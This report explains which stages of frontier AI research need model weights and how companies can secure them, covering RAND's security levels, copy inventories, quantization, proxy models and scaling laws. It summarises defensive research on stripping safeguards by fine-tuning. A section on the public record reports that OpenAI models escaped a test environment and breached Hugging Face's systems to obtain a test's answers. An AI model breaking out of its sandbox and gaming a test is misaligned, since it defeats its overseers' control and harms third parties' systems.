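# Which stages of AI research need the weights of a frontier model, and how to rebuild the work around fewer of them

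## What access to model weights means, and why developers restrict it

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, has so many weights that the files run to terabytes. Anyone with those files and the code to run them has the model, so the companies that build frontier models try to protect the weights from theft. But much of their research also uses the weights. Staff train them, fine-tune them for particular uses, test the resulting models for dangerous abilities, study the models' internal workings and serve them to customers. How tightly a company can restrict access without stopping this work depends on what each activity needs from the weights, and "access to the weights" can mean several different things.

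### How a model computes and learns

A language model takes in text as tokens (word fragments, each turned into numbers) and combines those numbers with its weights, layer by layer, to compute a score for every possible next token. This computation is called the forward pass, and the intermediate numbers it produces are called activations.

Training adds a second computation, the backward pass. The training software first compares the model's output with a target and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss. The backward pass then works back through the layers to calculate how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. The software uses them to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new text.

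For example, suppose a model has one weight, *w*, set to 2, and multiplies its input by *w*. The forward pass turns the input 3 into the output 6. If the right answer is 9 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (6 − 9)² = 9, and its gradient with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a step size of 0.01, the software raises *w* from 2 to 2.18, and the same input now gives 6.54, which is closer to 9.

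Training software rarely uses the gradient alone. The optimizer, which sets each step, keeps a running record of earlier gradients so that one odd batch of text does not disrupt training. This record is called the optimizer state, and in Adam, a widely used optimizer, it consists of two extra numbers for every weight. A team needs the optimizer state to resume an interrupted training run smoothly, but not to run a finished model.

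A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, often together with the optimizer state. Developers save checkpoints regularly during long training runs so that a hardware failure sets them back hours rather than months. Any checkpoint would be valuable to a thief, and the later ones are nearly as good as the finished model.

### The computation and the person who orders it

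In the one-weight example, the forward pass and the update both required *w*, but the person who wanted the training step didn't need to have it. Suppose *w* is kept on a locked machine. A researcher sends in the input, 3, and gets back the output, 6. Her own program, which holds the target, calculates how the loss depends on the output, 2 × (6 − 9) = −6, and sends that number to the machine. The machine multiplies it by the stored input to get the gradient, −18, and uses that to update *w*. The researcher chose the data and the loss used to train the model without ever reading the weight.

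The research organisation RAND (2024) proposed a similar division of labour in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), it suggested two services. One accepts inputs and returns the outputs of the model's last layer, and the other accepts gradients for that layer and carries them back through the model. RAND also observed that people use weights all the time, but that most uses do not require flexible read access to them. Any plan to reduce access depends on people being able to run computations that use the weights without having access to the weights themselves.

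A model's answers can reveal its weights. In the one-weight model, anyone who sends in 3 and receives 6 knows that *w* is 2. The weights are harder to work out when there are a trillion of them in many layers, but every answer still carries some information about them. Researchers have already used ordinary customer access to recover the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models (the tables that link tokens to the model's internal numbers). It is unclear whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, and the opinions RAND collected ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". So we have to ask how much an operation's results reveal and how often someone can repeat it, as well as whether it hands over a file.

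### Four kinds of access

The field has no settled terms for the degrees of access between holding the weight files and chatting with the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the options for outsiders on a scale from fully closed to fully open models, but the scale does not cover what a company's own staff can do. The categories below are therefore this report's own, though they draw on RAND's distinctions.

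*Possession* is the ability to read or copy the weight files. For example, a researcher has possession if they can copy last night's checkpoint to another server to see which layers changed most.

*Own code beside the weights* means running code of one's choice in a process that holds the weights. Someone who studies a model's internals might open a notebook on the machine that runs the model and write a few lines to record activations. She may not want the weights, but one more line would write them to disk or send them elsewhere. Much popular software for debugging and interpretability research provides full weight access, as RAND noted, so many researchers have this access without having asked for it. The same notebook is far less dangerous on a machine that can send data out only very slowly.

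With *fixed operations*, a service performs approved operations on the weights and returns only the agreed results. For example, a researcher fine-tuning a model sends a batch of examples and asks for one training step. Customers of some AI companies already fine-tune closed models on roughly these terms. Deciding what to approve takes care, because even a function that returns a single weight would reveal all of them if someone called it once for every weight. RAND also warned against a service that runs the model with any loss function the user supplies and returns the loss, because an engineer could easily use it to extract the weights.

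*Query access* means sending inputs to a model and receiving its outputs, as any customer does. A researcher who gives the model a thousand exam questions and scores the answers needs only query access.

### What a thief gains

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money, data and unpublished know-how. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and Bengio and colleagues put leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this. They only have to pay to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, and know its architecture (the arrangement of the layers), which they might infer from the weights.

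The thief also escapes the owner's supervision. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could ban the accounts of people who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, in part because its models run on systems it oversees. Nobody can ban the user of a stolen copy or recall the copy.

Safeguards inside the model give little protection once the weights are out. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). They used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top of the frozen model. Another team did comparable damage to a model's safety training with about a hundred examples. Llama 2 is an old model, and developers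 have since worked on making safeguards harder to remove, but Bengio and colleagues found that bad actors can still disable them by retraining. Tricking a model with clever prompts, by contrast, may produce unsafe behaviour for a while but does not create a fully unconstrained copy, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

A developer can lose control of a model's capabilities even if nobody steals the weights. Zhan and colleagues stripped protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, which is a fixed operation in the terms above. A competitor with only query access can also train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities, not weight files, from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI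 Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). The advantage from stealing a model is also temporary, since Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. But a thief gets that lead immediately and without the safeguards.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of a company's other secrets, because taking them means moving terabytes of data over a network or on a device. Architectures and research ideas are harder to guard because an engineer can remember them, and many colleagues need to know them anyway.

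### RAND's five security levels

The protection needed depends on who is attacking. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | What it asks for around the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls and an access log |
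| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Even authorised staff work through interfaces that hinder copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
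| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

Confidential computing, in the fourth row, is hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the host machine while a program works on them.

For research, the biggest change in access comes between SL2 and SL3. At SL2, the whole relevant development team may still have access to the weights. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, nobody has direct read access in ordinary work, and copying the full weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some developers have committed to protecting against criminal syndicates and insiders, the attackers covered by SL3, while others have made no public security commitments, according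 to Bengio and colleagues. No one could achieve SL5 when RAND wrote in 2024, but other groups have since drafted a standard for it.

The levels are based on expert judgement, not measurement. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. "SL4" is a useful shorthand for a kind of opponent and a list of measures, but it does not guarantee that the measures will stop that opponent.

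### Why each holder adds a route

RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could get model weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to armed break-ins. Many of them rely on a person or system that already has legitimate access.

An attacker who wants a model's weights can bribe an employee, threaten her family, steal her login or trick her into running a malicious file. He can also recruit her without saying whom he works for. If she thinks her company should be more open, for example, he can pose as someone who wants the same. RAND considers such approaches more feasible and less risky than most people assume.

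A program that holds the weights usually loads libraries that other people wrote, and a flaw in any of them may let an attacker run code where the weights are held. In December 2023, researchers disclosed such a flaw in Transformers, a library from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. In another case, attackers planted a malicious package in a pre-release version of PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit, and extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

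The weights can also be stolen from stray copies, such as backups, checkpoints left over from training, or a temporary copy that a researcher made and forgot, even if the company guards its main copy very well.

Small risks add up quickly when many people hold the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a one-in-200 chance per year of being the route by which the weights are stolen, independently of the others. With 20 holders, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 10 per cent. With 100 it is 39 per cent, and with 500 it is 92 per cent. Real holders are not equally vulnerable, and a capable attacker will look for the weakest, but the risk still rises with the number of holders.

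RAND's benchmark for SL3 allows at most 100 people to run arbitrary code on the weights under a cap on output, at most 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to make copies. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argued that better interfaces ease this conflict considerably, because researchers who can get their results through a constrained service no longer need access to the weights themselves.

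*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats weight theft as a risk for models used internally too. It judges that these models are probably no easier to steal than public ones, and possibly harder.

### The public record

Meta's language model leaked online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. RAND counted these as one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways.

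No confirmed theft appears to have become public between then and mid-October 2026. In the year's most prominent break-in, in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. They reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face said that the models it hosts were unaffected, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. In October, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* (Atkins, 2026) describes the alleged target as confidential conversations about the company's technology, so this case did not concern weights either.

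The clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Most intrusions by state-backed groups go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so a company whose weights have been stolen may see no sign of the theft.

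## Listing every step, program and copy that touches the weights

A company that wants to reduce access to its weights first has to find out who and what has access now. It needs a list of the research steps that use the weights, with the programs that run in each. It also needs a list of every place where copies end up, because a thief needs only one copy, and it could be one the company has forgotten. RAND asked companies to gather their copies on a small number of monitored systems as early as SL2, because many other controls depend on this step.

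Asking the teams is a good start, but people describe the work they planned and forget scripts written in a hurry. Storage logs are more complete, so whoever compiles the inventory can use them to list every account and program that opened a checkpoint in the past three months, then ask the owners what each one was for.

### A model with a trillion parameters

Suppose a model has one trillion weights, also called parameters. At two bytes each, a common format in training, they fill 2 terabytes (TB). At one byte each they fill 1 TB, and at four bits (half a byte) each, 0.5 TB.

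The state that a training run needs in order to resume is much larger. Wang, Ruwase and colleagues (2024), in *FastPersist*, a Microsoft paper on saving checkpoints faster, put it at about 14 bytes for each weight: 2 for the weight and 12 for the Adam optimizer. Eight of those 12 bytes hold the two running averages that Adam keeps for every weight, at four bytes each, as *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) explains. The other four hold a more precise copy of the weight itself, because the tiny change from a single training step would often disappear in rounding at two bytes. For the example model, the sum is:

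1 trillion × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 TB

Wang and colleagues' figures fit this. Their model with 0.7 billion weights produced a checkpoint of 10 gigabytes, and at 14 bytes per weight it would take 9.8. Other optimizers and number formats can need less, so the 14 TB figure rests on an assumption about how the company trains.

The optimizer's files need the same protection as the weight files. They include a more precise copy of the weights, so a thief who takes only the optimizer's files still has the model.

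### Five questions for each step

For every step on the list, the person compiling the inventory asks the same five questions.

Much of what people call training does not read the model's parameter values. Engineers don't need the weights to collect text, remove duplicates, split the text into tokens, plot the loss or grade answers the model has already written. They may still do this work on machines that can open the weight files, perhaps because those machines have the fastest disks, but it can move elsewhere immediately.

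The inventory should list all the code that runs in the same memory as the weights, including the company's reviewed software, the outside libraries it loads and anything an engineer has just written, and record who can change each of these. Three people cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* said that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models, and that nobody consistently tested those changes for security problems. An inventory that listed only "sandbox" would not have shown those changes. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

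*Does a person need to see the weights or only a result computed from them?* Hardly anyone reads weights. Reading all of the example model's weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years. A researcher usually wants a score, a plot or an average, which a program can compute without showing her the weights.

*Would a stand-in model give the same answer?* A stand-in is a smaller, randomly initialised or openly published model that a team uses in place of the real one. A stand-in is enough to test whether a program crashes, but testing whether the real model can help someone build a weapon requires the real weights. Many steps can be split into weeks of development on a stand-in and one run on the real weights.

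*What leaves afterwards, and how many bytes is it?* A table of test scores takes a few kilobytes, but some research results are bigger than the model. *Placement Semantics* gives the number of weights in a standard language model as roughly 12 × L × H², where L is the number of layers and H is the number of activations that each layer passes to the next. A model with 120 layers and a width of 26,400 therefore has about a trillion weights. Recording those activations after every layer, at two bytes each, produces 120 × 26,400 × 2 bytes, or 6.3 megabytes, per token. After about 160,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, a researcher has 1 TB. Many current models would produce less per token because they use only some of their weights for each token and have narrower layers. Still, a limit on outgoing data strict enough to stop a thief could also stop her experiment, unless she analyses the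 activations where they are stored and exports only a summary.

The answers suggest what to do with each step. If a step doesn't read the weights, or would work with a stand-in, the team can move it away from them. If it reads the real weights but its code rarely changes, and people want only the result, the company can offer it as a fixed operation. The hard cases are steps where someone has to keep changing the code that runs beside the real weights.

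### The questions applied to quantization

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers quantize a finished model before serving it, because a smaller model needs less memory and usually answers faster.

A simple method compresses weights in small groups. For example, a group might contain 0.82, −0.31, 0.05 and −0.70, and the program might store only whole numbers from −7 to 7, which fit in four bits. The program divides the largest weight by 7 to get a scale of about 0.117, then divides each weight by the scale and rounds to get 7, −3, 0 and −6. When the model runs, the serving software multiplies these by the scale to get 0.82, −0.35, 0 and −0.70. The smallest weight has become 0, and the rest are close to their original values. For the example model, this shrinks the file from 2 TB to 0.5 TB, plus about 3 per cent if every 128 weights share a two-byte scale.

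The computation reads all trillion weights and writes a complete new copy of the model. Judged by the first question alone, it looks like one of the most sensitive jobs in the company.

The code is less of a problem. An engineer might do this today by logging in to a machine that holds the checkpoint, loading it with an open-source library and running her own script. That access would let her copy the weights. But the script is short and changes little between models, so colleagues can review it once and then lock it.

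A researcher checking whether a compressed model still answers well needs its test scores and the average rounding error in each layer, not the individual weight values. If one layer has a large error, a chart of how its weights are distributed will often show why.

A model of the same shape with random weights is enough to test whether the job fits in memory, finishes on time and writes a file that the serving software can load. The last run still needs the real weights, because a test with random weights reveals little about lost quality. Trained models tend to contain a few unusually large values, which stretch the scale and push their neighbours towards zero, and random models lack them.

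The two final outputs are the 0.5 TB file, which goes to the serving machines, and a report, which goes to the engineer. The report holds ten four-byte numbers for each of 120 layers, or 4,800 bytes in total. The file is about 100 million times larger, so a company can easily give the engineer a channel that carries the report but is far too narrow for the model.

The company can therefore run quantization as an automatic job that nobody looks inside. The engineer picks a checkpoint and a bit width from a list of approved options. The job runs the locked code on an isolated machine, sends the new file straight to the serving store, tests it, returns the report and wipes its working disk. The engineer must not be able to choose where the file goes, because anyone who could start the job could then send a copy of the weights elsewhere.

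The tests should cover safety as well as quality, because a compressed model may be less safe than the original. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which quantization restored knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model.

Automation also leaves some people with access. A maintainer who can change the job's code without a second person's approval can get the weights at any time, so her name belongs in the inventory even if she never opens a checkpoint.

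### Where copies come from

Training routinely makes many more copies of the weights than quantization does. In a large run, the accelerators (specialised chips that train and run models) often work in groups. Each group holds the whole model, divided among its chips, and trains on different text. A run with 16 groups may therefore hold 16 copies of the weights, although some training software spreads parts of the model across the groups to save memory.

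One group writes each checkpoint to disk. The data first pass through the main processor's memory, because most systems could not yet send them directly from accelerator to disk as of 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. Some systems keep a snapshot in that memory and write it to disk later. If the program crashes while the snapshot is there, the operating system may save the contents of the program's memory to a file, called a crash dump, so that engineers can find the fault. The dump then contains weights too, and it may be kept in ordinary log storage that many employees can read.

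Saving often limits the work lost when a run fails. If a run saves every 100 steps, a failure loses 50 steps on average. With 10,000 accelerators and 20 seconds per step, that is 50 × 20 × 10,000 seconds, or about 2,800 accelerator-hours per failure. Wang and colleagues built a system that saves after every step and slows training by less than 5 per cent. The number of copies depends mainly on how many checkpoints a company keeps, so frequent saving need not add to it if each new checkpoint overwrites an older one.

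Once training ends, copies of the weights spread to people and systems that had no part in it. Teams fine-tune the model and save each version. Serving machines load it into memory and may keep the file on a local disk to restart quickly. Cloud partners receive a copy so their customers can use the model. Storage systems make backups automatically, so a researcher who deletes an old checkpoint may leave behind a backup she has never seen.

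The company can find some stray copies of the weights by computing a short fingerprint for each block of a known checkpoint and scanning all its disks for matches. This works only for exact copies, because fine-tuning and quantization change the bytes. The scan should also flag any very large file in a format used to store model weights.

### A count for an invented company

The table below shows how many copies of the example model a company might hold shortly after release. All the assumptions are illustrative and describe no real company.

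| Where the copies are | Assumption | Copies | Total size (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from training | 100-day run; one kept per week, plus the last three | 17 | 238 |
| Backups of those checkpoints | One each, at another site | 17 | 238 |
| Finished model | One main file and one backup, two bytes per weight | 2 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 20 candidates, two bytes per weight | 20 | 40 |
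| Quantized files | One at one byte per weight, one at four bits | 2 | 1.5 |
| Researchers' working copies | 10, two bytes per weight | 10 | 20 |
| Crash dumps | Three sets, each adding up to a whole model at one byte per weight | 3 | 3 |
| Partners' clouds | Two partners with one stored file each, one byte per weight | 2 | 2 |
| Memory of serving machines | 200 running copies, one byte per weight | 200 | 200 |
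| Local disks of serving machines | One file for each running copy | 200 | 200 |
| **Total** | | **473** | **946.5** |

Serving accounts for 400 of the 473 copies. The same software loads the same file onto the same kind of machine each time, so one well-designed system can protect them all. The other 73 are in eight kinds of place, with different owners and software, and will probably take more work to protect.

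Suppose the storage team removes the optimizer state from the 14 weekly checkpoints, since nobody plans to resume training from them. Each checkpoint would shrink from 14 TB to 2 TB, freeing 336 TB including the backups, but every copy of the model would remain. Deleting the checkpoints and their backups would remove 28 copies, though the earliest are much weaker than the finished model, and researchers who study how abilities develop during training might object. If the company instead kept a checkpoint from every hour of the run, it would have 2,400 before backups.

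### How many people have access

Shah and colleagues write that many people have access to the weights because collecting data, pre-training a model and then refining it takes work from many teams. Their first remedy is "least privilege", a standard principle in computer security under which people get access only if they need it, and only for as long as they need it. The principle covers entry to buildings and computing clusters as well as software.

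Least privilege needs upkeep because people keep their permissions after projects end or they change teams. Shah and colleagues want a dedicated team to continuously monitor who can access each part of the infrastructure and how they use it. The team would look for access it can withdraw and for odd behaviour, such as early signs that someone has tricked an employee. Like RAND, Shah and colleagues also call for interfaces that let people work on a model without direct access to its weights.

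Reviewing the logs identifies only some of the unnecessary access. Suppose 60 people have permission to read checkpoints and the logs show that 25 did so in the past quarter. The team can withdraw the other 35 permissions with little argument. But the logs can't show whether those 25 people needed to open the files. If ten of them were running quantization scripts, an automatic job could run the scripts instead, and the company could withdraw those ten permissions too.

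Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to the most critical production systems. Someone who needs access asks a coworker to grant it for a limited time and gives a reason. Anthropic also lists two-party authorization and limits on outgoing bandwidth among the protections for weights in its ASL-3 standard, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was "further controlling access to model weights".

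Public counts of the people with access to a company's model weights are hard to find. Shah and colleagues give no number for Google DeepMind. NDTV describes how widely OpenAI's staff could read a shared code repository, but OpenAI says the repository does not contain the weights, so the number of people who could read it is weak evidence of how many can access the model. RAND's limits for SL3 are recommendations, not counts of any company's staff.

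A company counting which of its staff have access to the weights should include more than the researchers. Storage and backup administrators can often read the files they manage, and engineers who approve code for an automatic job can change what it does with the weights. If a partner hosts the model, some of the partner's employees may belong on the list too.

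## Moving work to smaller, random or public models

A lot of research on frontier models doesn't need the frontier weights, and some of it has to happen before they exist. A company can't choose training data by testing the finished model, so its researchers train small models and extrapolate. An engineer can test whether a serving program crashes by filling the model with random numbers. A safety researcher can often try an idea first on a public model. Researchers can move all this work off the machines that hold the frontier weights, provided they know when a substitute model is likely to produce wrong results.

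### Ranking datasets with small models

Teams use small models, often called proxy models, to decide how strictly to filter the training text and how much code, mathematics and web text to include. They train a small model on each version of the data and choose the version whose model does best, because training a full-size model on each one would cost far too much.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often experiments on small models identify the better dataset for training a larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets with different sources and filters. They used three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the text, for a total of 1,050 models. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that worked better for the small models also worked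 better for the largest ones. At 150 million parameters, the results matched for about 80 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run used about 2 per cent of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

Some of the wrong calls probably did little harm. For some datasets, the scores of the 1-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across seeds, so many pairs must have been close to a tie.

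On hard tests, small models do no better than guessing, so counting right answers can't separate good data from bad. Suppose two small models both choose the wrong answer, but one gave the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the other 0.24. Counting right answers gives both zero, while scoring by probability ranks the second model higher. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by these probabilities, predictions for two coding tests went from near chance to about 80 per cent correct, but predictions for two maths tests stayed near chance.

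Choosing a mixture is harder than choosing between finished datasets, because the possible proportions are endless. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure used for Olmo 3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The team first trains a few dozen tiny models, each on different proportions. It then fits a formula that predicts test performance from the proportions, and uses a program to find the mixture with the best predicted performance that doesn't repeat scarce text too often. The number of tiny models needed grows linearly with the number of data categories. The team trains three per category plus three more, which comes to 75 models for 24 topics.

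Those models can be very small, but not as small as some teams have made them. Chen and colleagues compared how small models ranked the mixtures with how models with 1 billion parameters ranked them. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.89 for models with 15 million parameters or more. It was only 0.73 for models with 1 million, a size that an earlier method had recommended.

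### When the small models were wrong

The best data mixture can also change as models grow. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, found that larger models did best with more general knowledge and less maths and code. They tried several mixtures on a model with 55 billion parameters that used 1.2 billion of them for each token. A mixture tuned on small models and reused unchanged scored 51.4 per cent on a weighted average of seven tests, while one adjusted for the growth in model size scored 53.2. Both beat the 49.6 scored by a mixture that people had designed and picked by trying many candidates on the large model itself.

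Some reversals are much larger. When good text is scarce, a company may train on it several times. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) tested how many passes are best. On a collection of mathematical text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes did better in all twelve comparisons, with half as much training. The loss was about 0.5 lower, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about 1.7 times as much probability.

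Their simplest formula for the loss after *r* passes, in a model with *N* parameters, shows how this can happen:

loss = constant + B/√r + P × N × r

The second term is the benefit of more training, which shrinks with each pass, and the third is the harm from repetition, which grows with model size. Setting the slope to zero gives a best *r* proportional to N^(−2/3), so a model ten times larger should make about 4.6 times fewer passes. A team that tested only one small size would miss this dependence on model size. But the formula is not accurate enough to use alone. For the mathematical text at 520 million parameters, it gave 4 passes as the best number, when 8 worked better.

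The ranking of two datasets can flip even when the model size stays the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained the same small model on a public dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results at one learning rate (the size of each training step), but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher rate. Data teams usually compare datasets at a single learning rate, and the team training the large model later tunes the rate for the chosen dataset. The data team may therefore choose a dataset only because it suited the rate used in the comparison.

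A single training step shows why. A step of size *s* improves the model by roughly *as* − *bs*², where *a* depends on how well the training text matches the test text and *b* on the curvature of the loss. Suppose one dataset gives an improvement of 10*s* − 50*s*² and another gives 8*s* − 20*s*². The first dataset improves the model more at a step size of 0.01 (0.095 versus 0.078), but less at a step size of 0.1 (0.5 versus 0.6).

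Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting models perform poorly, but ranking datasets by their results is more reliable. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between the small models' results and those of a larger model tuned separately for each dataset rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92.

Most of these experiments stop at about a billion parameters, a thousandth the size of the example model in the previous section. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two well-known mixture methods also come with no guarantee that their results will hold beyond the sizes and data tested. A frontier developer can get better evidence than has been published, because it can check its earlier small-scale predictions against every large model it trains.

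### Scaling laws and settings tuned on small models

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to several small training runs, that predicts the loss of a bigger one. A common form is

loss = E + A / C^α

where *C* is the computing used, *E* is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, and *A* and *α* come from the fit. Suppose the floor is 1.5 and the gap above it shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in computing. If the first run has a loss of 3.10, the next two should reach 2.78 and 2.52, and a run with 10,000 times the computing of the first should reach 2.16.

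Researchers use such curves to compare architectures. Suppose a second design starts worse, at 3.30, but its gap shrinks by a quarter each time. At 10,000 times the computing, it would reach 2.07 and beat the first design, even though a test at the smallest size would have favored the first.

Fitting curves has not always been worth the extra work. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting them to their datasets, and none led to better choices than simply ranking the datasets at one small model size with the same computing budget. But the trends often crossed, so a better fitting method could still improve on the ranking.

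Scaling laws predict how good a model will be, but a team also has to choose its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. The best learning rate for a narrow model is usually too high for a wide one. Each unit adds up contributions from all the units in the previous layer, so if that layer is 32 times wider and every weight changes by the same amount, the total can change by 32 times as much.

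The muTransfer method (2022) corrects for this. The team tunes a small model, then divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the ratio of the large model's width to the small one's, and divides their starting weights by the square root of that ratio. If the best rate at a width of 256 is 0.004, the rate at a width of 8,192, which is 32 times wider, is 0.004 ÷ 32 = 0.000125, and the starting weights are about 5.7 times smaller. In the original experiments, settings tuned on a model with 40 million parameters worked for one with 6.7 billion, and the search used 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model, according to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025).

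Newer results mostly support the method for changes in width, but less so for depth. In *Summer-22B* (2026), a paper on training a video model, learning rates tuned at 30 million parameters needed little adjustment at 1 billion. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings from a small image model with 12 layers worked for models of similar depth but left a much deeper one undertrained, probably because its steps were too large.

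The learning rate needs a separate correction for the length of training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a rule based on the cube root of the number of steps, while the Summer-22B team found that a square root worked. For a run 100 times longer, the first rule changes the learning rate by a factor of 4.6 and the second by a factor of 10, so a company can't safely use either without testing it on its own models. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which muTransfer helped mainly early in training, unless the researchers adjusted weight decay, a setting that steadily pulls weights towards zero.

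Research on data, architecture and hyperparameters doesn't use frontier weights, so the people doing it can lose access to frontier checkpoints with little effect on their work. As *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* notes, a developer can typically train a frontier model only once at full size, so it has to tune on small models whether or not it worries about theft. Those small models are worth little to a thief, but the lessons drawn from them may be among the company's most valuable secrets and need separate protection.

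### Random weights for systems work

To make models run faster, engineers write kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator), work out how to split a model across many chips, and build the software that serves it. Most of this work depends on the model's shape, not on what it has learned. Multiplying two matrices takes the same operations whatever numbers they contain, and whether 1 TB of weights fits on 16 chips with 80 GB of memory each depends only on those sizes.

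vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, has a "dummy" loader that fills a model with random values. An engineer can use it to start a full-size copy of the company's architecture, send it thousands of requests and look for crashes, memory leaks and slow connections between chips. No checkpoint ever reaches the test machines. The answers will be nonsense, so the engineer has to fix their length in advance to get a realistic load.

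The main exception for speed is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A random router won't distribute tokens the way a trained one does, and that distribution affects speed. Suppose a layer has 128 experts, each token uses 8, and 4,096 tokens arrive together. Each expert then receives 256 tokens on average. But a trained router might send 1,024 tokens of computer code to a single expert, and the chip that holds it would have four times the average work while the others waited.

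The engineer still doesn't need the weights, because a reviewed program can run the real model on typical requests and count how many tokens each expert receives. For 120 layers, at four bytes per count, the table of counts is about 61 kilobytes. She can then make the random model's router match those counts.

A kernel's numerical accuracy also depends on the values it processes. A low-precision kernel may handle random weights perfectly but overflow or lose detail on the few very large values in a real model, which also complicate quantization. Putting some large values in the random model will catch many of these faults. The last test should run the old and new kernels on the real weights with the same inputs and return only the largest difference between their outputs and the test scores.

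Some methods for speeding up inference also need real weights. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, so the speedup depends on how many of the drafted tokens the large model accepts. With random weights, it would accept almost none.

### Public models for safety research

A safety researcher can inspect an open-weight model's internals, retrain it or remove its safeguards on a machine with no connection to the company's own weights. How much she learns about the frontier model depends partly on how far the open model lags behind it.

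Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it identified the strongest open model on an index that combines many benchmarks, then found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly ahead of it. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

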